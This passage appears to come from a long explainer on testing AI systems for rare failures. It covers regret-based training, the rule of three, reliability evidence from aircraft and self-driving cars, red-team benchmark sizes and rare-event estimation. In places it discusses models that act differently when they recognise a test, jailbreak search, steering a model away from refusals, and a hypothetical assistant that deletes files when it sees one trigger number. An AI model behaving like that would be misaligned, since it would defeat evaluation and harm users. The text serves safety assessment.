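Minimizing the largest shortfall from the best achievable score, known as minimax regret, rules out such policies. The mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy could in principle be optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of zero falls at most 0.01 short of the best score in any maze, and so at most 0.01 short on average under any deployment distribution over the same set of mazes. The proof is easy because it assumes the policy is already within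 0.01 of the best score in every maze. Achieving that is much harder than coming within 0.01 on average, so experiments have to show whether training can get close.

### Training on the mazes with the most regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws mazes from a fixed distribution, with methods that look for mazes where the mouse's regret is high and train on those more often. One method stores and replays these mazes, and another, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of them. They varied the weight of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three environments and tested the mice on distinguishing levels only.

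| Environment | Proxy goal | Weight that ordinary training needed | Results of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, some at lower weights |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Most versions coped with lower weights |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every weight above zero with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

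At a weight of 1%, regret-based training taught the mouse to look for the cheese, while ordinary training taught it to look for the corner. The mice that failed were still competent, since they found the cheese in ordinary mazes and reached the corner in the others.

Longer training can reduce the slack, and it helped a little. With the cheese on a dish and a weight of 0.1%, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. At lower weights, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods had in 200 million. Earlier researchers found 2% sufficient in a different game, which also suggests that no single threshold applies everywhere.

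Regret-based training failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the method to find, since replay can't store a maze that never appears. ACCEL succeeded even when those levels had a weight of zero in training, but only if its edits could move the cheese. Some mice that did well overall still did badly when the cheese was in particular positions.

In the keys-and-chests environment, the method's success depended heavily on how it estimated the best achievable score. The practical version used the highest score the mouse had ever reached in each maze, which is too low if the mouse has never played that maze well. The method then underestimates the regret and passes over the mazes that matter. ACCEL succeeded when it was given exact scores from a program that solved each maze, but nobody has such a program for most real tasks.

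Training on the mazes with the lowest scores, instead of those with the highest regret, failed badly. In the corner environment, typically about 80% of the mazes this method stored were unsolvable because walls blocked the mouse from reaching the cheese. The mice learned little from these mazes and did poorly even in ordinary ones.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and that the reward on those levels is correct. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze. For the assistant in the running example, a developer would need realistic versions of the rare requests and a grader that reliably recognises a good reply. If the grader rewarded confident but dangerous advice, regret-based training would focus on the requests where the assistant still withheld it.

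## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

Neither a system's good average nor its training history shows whether it fails on a particular rare task, so someone has to test it on that task. If the test finds no failures, a larger test is stronger evidence that failures are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each request with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it handles n requests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which this chance is 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20:

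1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n test prompts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized in a medical journal in 1983. Passing 520 prompts without a failure bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. Bounding it at one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. If there is one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the same bound takes about 47,000 prompts.

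For the assistant in the running example, the choice of prompts matters as much as their number. An auditor can show that it fails on at most 10% of the rare, high-stakes requests by testing 29 of them and finding no failures. With ordinary traffic, the auditor would have to show that the average failure rate is at most 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 requests without a failure. About 30 of those would be of the rare kind, so both tests include roughly the same number of relevant examples. Assistant A never fails on the rare kind, but it would not pass the larger test because it would fail on about 300 ordinary requests.

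Testing the rare kind of situation directly requires many examples when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Showing that its failure rate is at most one in 10,000 takes 30,000 examples, and if real users supplied 100 a month, collecting them would take 25 years.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Safety engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. A widely quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that the requirement is met would take three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000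 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

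Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with *reliability growth models*. The tester runs a program until it fails, fixes the bug, repeats, and extrapolates the falling failure rate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

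Testing has diminishing returns because it finds the frequent bugs first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. Their flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. If a system instead received one input a day, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing would shrink to 1.3 years. An AI assistant is closer to the second case, since testers can run many separate requests at once. But someone must also decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than running the program.

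Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from the Bayesian side, where probabilities express an observer's degree of belief. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, and has watched a system run for t₀ hours without failing:

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and a 95% chance of running another 53. An observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before expecting an even chance of a billion more.

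A good record on earlier projects gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the corresponding formula, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the next system an 11-in-12 chance of success. The 8% chance that it will not succeed is far too high for an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically.

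### Miles without a fatality

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. This is the rule of three again, because average drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

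Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

A decade later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million in the first calculation. Its total through March was just over 220 million, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in early July. The table compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, using counts calculated from the published differences and percentages.

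| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance is unlikely to explain even the last row. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 7.8. That would still be 87% below the human figure, if that figure is accurate. An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller but still large difference, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

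Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

These miles came from cars already in service, so they could not have served as proof of safety before those cars were released. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not drive far enough before release, and Waymo's record does not contradict that. Waymo bases its release decisions on a safety case and uses the crash data to check them afterwards.

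The record also covers only some kinds of driving. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The cities it covers get little or no snow, so the crash rates provide no direct evidence of how the cars would drive in a blizzard.

### Starting from partial evidence

Testers usually have some evidence before they start, which may include how engineers built the system, how similar systems performed and what simulations showed. In principle, Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the test results, but it needs a prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

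In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", the example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring answer.

Suppose an auditor is 80% confident that an assistant fails at most one request in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it fails at most one in 10,000. The calculation for a clean test runs as follows:

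1. Put the 80% on a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000. This is the worst rate the belief allows, so a clean result favours it least.
2. Put the other 20% just above one in 10,000. Among the unacceptable rates, this one is the most likely to produce a clean result.
3. Multiply each share by its chance of producing n clean requests, and find the n at which the first product makes up 95% of the total.

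The answer is about 17,300 requests. The table shows how it changes with the auditor's initial confidence.

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean requests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 30,000 failure-free tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. That confidence level describes how often the rule errs, not how strongly anyone believes the result. With a method that also uses the auditor's prior beliefs, strong prior evidence can remove most of the testing. A 50% belief removes none, because the method assumes the worst about everything the auditor left unstated.

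The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that an auditor who is already confident enough doesn't need to test at all, so the argument is only as good as the evidence for the initial belief. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about aircraft software. If engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 hours, they must essentially believe before testing that the software meets the million-hour figure.

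The method still has practical uses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that it could make testing self-driving cars feasible if prior confidence is fairly high. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a newer version called "confidence bootstrapping". A company starts with a small deployment, conservatively estimates the chance of getting through the next limited period without a failure, and expands as its failure-free record grows. This limits the early risk but does not remove it, because the evidence still comes from exposing the first users to that risk.

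### What a clean benchmark can establish

Kaur applies similar reasoning to red-team benchmarks, sets of prompts that try to make a language model produce harmful answers. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model's rate of harmful answers is elevated; under the other, it is acceptable, for example half as high. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

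likelihood ratio = ((1 − elevated rate)/(1 − acceptable rate))ⁿ

A ratio of 1 would mean the result is no evidence either way. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio for a clean result is 0.77, and someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely beforehand should give the higher rate a probability of 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%.

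The next table extends this to other rates and adds the effect of finding exactly one harmful answer in the 520. The acceptable rate is always half the elevated one, and the starting probability is 50%.

| Elevated rate | Probability of the elevated rate after a clean result | After one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |
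| 0.001% | 50% | 67% |

For rare harms, a clean result provides almost no evidence, while one failure always roughly doubles the odds. The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 0.133%, which Kaur calls the *crossing rate*. Below that rate, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. The crossing rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts in the benchmark, so with 100,000 prompts it falls to about 0.0007%.

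Kaur correctly emphasizes that above the crossing rate, the clean sheet is the stronger evidence. But if the elevated rate is 1%, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate would have produced about five. The elevated rate must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for one failure to count against the model and still be weaker evidence than a clean sheet. A reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful answer, which no clean result can disprove.

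There is also a rate below which no affordable benchmark provides much evidence. It depends on the largest feasible number of prompts, N, and the likelihood ratio the tester wants to reach, τ. If the acceptable rate is r times the elevated one:

lowest rate a clean result can address ≈ −ln τ/(N × (1 − r))

Kaur sets N at 100,000. Even if the tester wants only to halve the odds of an elevated rate, the boundary is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 conversations from one model for their study of simulated deployment, and a test of that size would move the boundary to about one in 500,000. The rate of a harm that arises once in ten million prompts would still be far below that.

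How small τ should be depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the hypotheses start out equally likely, Kaur's rule requires the clean result to shift the odds a hundredfold. The table gives the number of clean prompts needed for several standards.

| Standard | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
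| Odds shift tenfold towards half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold towards half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

In the first column, a few hundred prompts are enough to certify that the rate of a common harm is below 1%, and AdvBench meets the first two standards. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and proposes that when a test finds no failures, developers also publish the upper bound on the failure rate that the result supports.

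### An audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to meet the first standard for a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough for a rate of 0.1%. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would give none on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

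Comparing two models' harm rates takes more testing than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If a new model halves a 1% harm rate, the chance of detecting the improvement ranges from 15% with the smallest suite to 59% with the largest. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

The audit checks only whether the suites are large enough. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, and the suites don't all measure the same thing. XSTest, the smallest, tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the largest, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions.

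Kaur also compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. Finding no failures on these prompts is therefore weak evidence about everyday traffic. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

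Testers can also get stronger evidence by using a skilled red team. Suppose the team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt would then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. If the team would also succeed against 90% of safe models, its failure would be no evidence of safety, so testers need to know both success rates. These figures are illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require models already known to be safe or unsafe.

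### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations treat each prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from a few templates. If 520 prompts consisted of ten near-copies of each of 52 originals, and the model always treated the copies alike, the tester would have only 52 trials, and the bound would be about 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

The copies are usually only partly alike, so statisticians divide the number of prompts by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their results. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the bound on the failure rate rises to roughly 2%. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but any positive correlation makes a test with no failures more likely at a given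 failure rate, and therefore weaker evidence that failures are rare.

Repeated sampling can also make a failure rate hard to interpret. Anthropic sampled five responses from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 prompts, and reported in 2023 that for four prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The report did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could therefore estimate the failure rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

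Messages in a red-teaming conversation are even less independent, because the tester chooses each one based on the model's last reply. Kaur counts a hundred such messages as one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to runs that may depend on one another, so an assessor can state how confident they are that the runs are independent instead of assuming it.

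### When the system changes

A test record without failures applies only to the version tested. If a developer tests one version on 30,000 requests, updates it and tests the new version on 3,000, both without failures, the rule of three bounds the new version's failure rate at one in 1,000. Pooling the results would lower the bound to one in 11,000, but that bound is valid only if the update did not raise the failure rate.

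Even an update meant to fix a fault can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce reliability, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time after it. Waymo combines miles from many software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect on crashes, but it assesses each new release separately because a recent change for the worse might not show in the pooled figure.

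Starting again from zero after every change would waste relevant evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) instead gives a vehicle's old record less weight when the vehicle moves to a new but similar area, then combines it with the new record using conservative Bayesian inference. The result depends on the assumed similarity of the two areas, which the assessor has to justify.

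### When the grader is wrong

A test with no recorded failures may still include failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses half of all failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 520 prompts with no recorded failures show only that the rate is below about 1.15%. If the grader misses every failure of one kind, such as confident but dangerous medical advice, no number of prompts will bound how often that kind occurs.

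False alarms cause the opposite problem. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers will produce about 30 false alarms in a test of 30,000 answers. People can review 30 answers, but the tester can report a clean result only if the reviewers correctly dismiss every alarm.

The harm rate a test measures also depends on the grading standard. As Kaur points out, a stricter grader that counts borderline answers as harmful will find a higher rate, possibly high enough for a benchmark of ordinary size to measure. If that grader flags all of the worst answers, an upper bound on this rate is also an upper bound on the rate of the worst answers, but it may be much too loose to be useful.

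Finally, if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a large, independent and correctly graded sample measures only how it behaves when tested.

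## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

By the rule of three, about 300,000 requests without a failure are enough to show that an assistant fails at most once in 100,000 requests. Measuring a rate that low takes many more requests, because the random error in a count of rare failures is roughly the square root of the count. A tester therefore needs about 100 failures to know the rate to within 10%. At one failure per 100,000 requests, finding that many takes about ten million requests, which is 14 times the number of conversations OpenAI's Deployment Simulation study had for GPT-5.4.

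Researchers can estimate these rates with fewer tests in four main ways. They can test more heavily where failures cluster, estimate the rate of severe failures in stages starting from milder ones, extrapolate from the riskiest requests they have tested, or use the network's internal activity. Each approach replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester oversamples requests that are likely to fail, then weights each result to correct for this. The weight is the density ratio from earlier, a request's share of ordinary traffic divided by its share of the test.

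Suppose a maths problem contains a number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and a model fails 1% of the time when the number is 35 and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.01%, so it will fail about one of 10,000 random problems. If the tester uses 35 in half of the problems, the model will fail about 50 of the 10,000. Since 35 is now 50 times as common as in random problems, each failure counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is still about one in 10,000, but it is based on 50 failures instead of one.

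This works only if the tester knows that 35 causes trouble. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the *cross-entropy method* to find such values automatically. They took nine templates for school maths problems, varied the names and numbers to get about 100,000 versions of each, and tested three small models as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems, at first giving every name and number an equal chance.
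2. Collect the problems that the model gets wrong, and weight each by its density ratio.
3. Make the names and numbers in those problems more likely in the next batch, moving a tenth of the way towards their share of the failures.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix the result with 10% to 50% of the original distribution, so that no problem becomes too unlikely.
6. Draw problems from this mixture and calculate the reweighted failure rate.

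The method saves work because failures cluster. In three cases that the researchers highlight, a single value accounted for most of a model's failures on a template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 86% of its mistakes on a sugar-and-water problem when the ratio included one cup of water, which it wrongly converted into teaspoons. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on a juggling problem involved the fraction 2/7. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures occurred when an area was 35, and it repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

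Gemini's template also produced the largest reduction, with 156 times fewer problems needed for an equally precise estimate. On the other templates, no reduction was larger than about 17-fold. But the 156-fold figure counted a "failure" only when a majority vote of 16 answers was wrong or tied. With votes of eight answers the reduction was less than threefold, and with four there was almost none. Voting removes random slips and leaves a model's consistent mistakes, which cluster more. Users usually get a single answer, so the smaller reductions may be a better guide to everyday use.

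Even these savings are somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes, kept those whose 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time, and reported the best. A tester who does not know the true rate cannot choose a batch size that way.

The results cover only 18 of the 27 combinations of model and template, because the others produced too few failures. When a million draws produced none, the researchers could report only an upper bound on the failure rate, 0.00053%. The cross-entropy method cannot solve this problem, because a batch without failures gives step 3 nothing to work with, and the next batch comes from the same distribution as before. The tester therefore has to find the first failures by ordinary sampling.

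Finding one cluster can also make another easier to miss. Suppose the method has learned to concentrate on the number 35, and 10,000 of the final 100,000 problems come from the original distribution. If a second, unrelated cluster causes one failure per million problems in that distribution, only about one test in 100 will include an example. That test will greatly overstate the second cluster's failure rate and the other 99 will miss it, so the estimates are correct on average. But the 99 tests that miss the cluster may still produce narrow confidence intervals.

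### Reweighting a model's replies

A model can also fail at random on a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

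To estimate these rates with fewer samples, the researchers made a less safe version of each model by adding a *steering vector* to its internal activations to make refusals less likely. They sampled replies from this version and reweighted them. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the less safe version as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method gave about the same estimates as direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

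The rates depended heavily on wording. For one request, the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 when another model rephrased the question without trying to make it more effective. The lower estimate is far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, but the contrast shows that a low rate for one wording is weak evidence about the rate for another.

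The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It also assumes that the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful replies as the original. If the original sometimes gives confident but dangerous advice, and steering only makes it more willing to answer criminal requests, the samples may contain none of that advice.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

A tester can also break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, one could estimate a starter's chance of winning a marathon by multiplying the share of starters who reach the leading group by the share of that group who win. In *subset simulation*, the tester multiplies probabilities in the same way, but chooses the stages during the test.

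Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a system called RareTrap that applies this method to language models. One of the failures they studied was a reply that runs to at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. RareTrap estimates its probability as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and measure the length of each reply.
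2. Set a threshold that the longest 10% of replies reach, and keep the 100 prompts that produced them.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the reply below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least 10% of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Qwen3-14B, an open model, this took three stages.

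| Stage | Prompts considered | Length to reach | Share that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 440 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | Those with replies of at least 440 tokens | 645 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | Those with replies of at least 645 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 33.1% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.331%, or about one prompt in 300. RareTrap ran the model 2,800 times, since each stage after the first needs only 900 new prompts. Direct sampling with 2,800 prompts would have produced about nine replies of 20,000 tokens, while the last stage alone contained 331. Those 331 give less information than the same number of independent examples, because many came from variations on the same few prompts.

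The advantage grows as the event becomes rarer. Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million event would take six stages and about 5,500 runs, whereas direct sampling would need about a million runs to produce one example. In four comparisons with direct sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. These comparisons could cover only rates that direct sampling can measure, so RareTrap's accuracy at much lower rates is untested.

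RareTrap's rates apply to an artificial distribution of prompts, not to real use. To create each prompt, the system draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a "surrogate" model. Changing the surrogate can greatly change the result. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for only 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's.

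With the same surrogate, the estimates were one in 76 for GPT-5.4 and about one in 3,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. These estimates compare how the two models handle strange strings, and do not predict how often their users will get runaway replies. Eshra and colleagues call such rates "controlled reference measures". To estimate a rate for real use, a tester would need a way to vary real requests while keeping the mix realistic.

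The method also needs a scale that measures how close milder cases are to the failure. Reply length is one such scale, but many failures have no obvious equivalent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers an ideal score for a partly written reply, which is the probability that it will end in failure. Before the model has written anything, that probability is the failure rate, so a tester who could calculate the score would already know the rate.

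Testers have to use an approximate score for how likely a partly written reply is to end in the rare event. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) derive this score from the model's internal representations. Their method periodically shifts sampling towards the replies with higher scores, and it was more efficient than direct sampling on safety-related tasks.

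### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues forecast risks that are too rare to appear in a test by looking for a trend among the riskiest queries. Their method starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour:

1. Estimate this probability, p, for each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
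3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and forecasting from the line means assuming that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase.

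| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

In this example, a developer who saw no failures among 1,000 queries would learn that a deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include a query that produces a failure about once in every 60 attempts.

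The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, forecasting for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

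Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful text, which can be calculated without sampling replies. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of any one wording understates the risk. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead.

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the trend among the ten riskiest tested queries continues to rarer ones. If those ten are all variations on one weak jailbreak, they contain no information about an unrelated jailbreak that works every time.

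### Using the network's internal activity

The methods so far need examples of the failure, of milder versions of it, or of requests with some chance of causing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for a method that needs none of these. They gave random sequences of tokens to language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The researchers had measured these rates with about 4.3 billion inputs, but they allowed each method to run the model only 65,536 times.

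One method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the network's final activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent and combines each input's first part with every input's second part. This turns 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Suppose a failure requires two unusual internal conditions at once, and each occurs on one input in 1,000. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is one in a million, so 65,536 runs will probably include no failures. Each condition will still appear about 65 times, which lets the method estimate the failure rate without having seen a failure. If the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low.

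This method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling based on a search for suitable inputs. However, the researchers had adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, which a tester would not normally know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, while quadratic logit decomposition overestimated the rates.

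Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that applies splitting to the activations, moving them in small steps towards values that would produce the target token. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The splitting method can reach activations that no actual text would produce, and nobody has shown that it works on models of modern size. They therefore describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

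In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated rates without running any inputs through the network. They used the network's weights to calculate how the averages, correlations and higher-order statistics of its activations change from layer to layer. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples.

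So far this method works well only for simple networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that the calculation does not account for, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

### Why finding a failure does not give its rate

In adversarial search, the tester looks for any input that makes the system fail, for example by repeatedly changing a prompt to make a harmful reply more likely. This can show that a failure is possible much faster than random sampling can, but unlike the methods above, it does not estimate how often the failure will occur.

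Suppose a search finds a prompt of 20 tokens that makes an assistant give dangerous advice. If the prompt is a meaningless string from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of producing it at random is about one in 10⁹⁴. If the assistant failed because the prompt mentions a child's dose, one request in 500 might cause the same problem. The tester cannot tell from the failure alone which case applies. A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive. Jones and colleagues point out that the testers may have tried the wrong kind of attack or stopped too early.

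A search for failures can sometimes also be used to estimate how often they occur. Wu and Hilton turned an algorithm for finding jailbreaks into an importance-sampling method by calculating how likely each input was under the search and under the original distribution. This works when a program generates the inputs with known probabilities, but not with a human red team, whose probability of writing a given input is unknown.

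The failure rate in ordinary traffic may not matter much for deliberate misuse, because attackers reuse the prompts that work. A search that finds such a prompt before attackers do gives the developer a chance to fix the problem.

### A failure with nothing leading up to it

An isolated failure is the hardest case for these methods. Suppose every request to an assistant carries a random nine-digit reference number. The assistant deletes the user's files if the number is 402718356 and completes every other request perfectly, including one numbered 402718357. The failure rate is one in a billion, so a service that handles a billion requests a day would delete someone's files about once a day.

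| Method | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, one million requests | No failures, 99.9% of the time | The sample is too small |
| Cross-entropy method, ten batches of 100,000 | The same | Without a first failure, the sampling distribution never changes |
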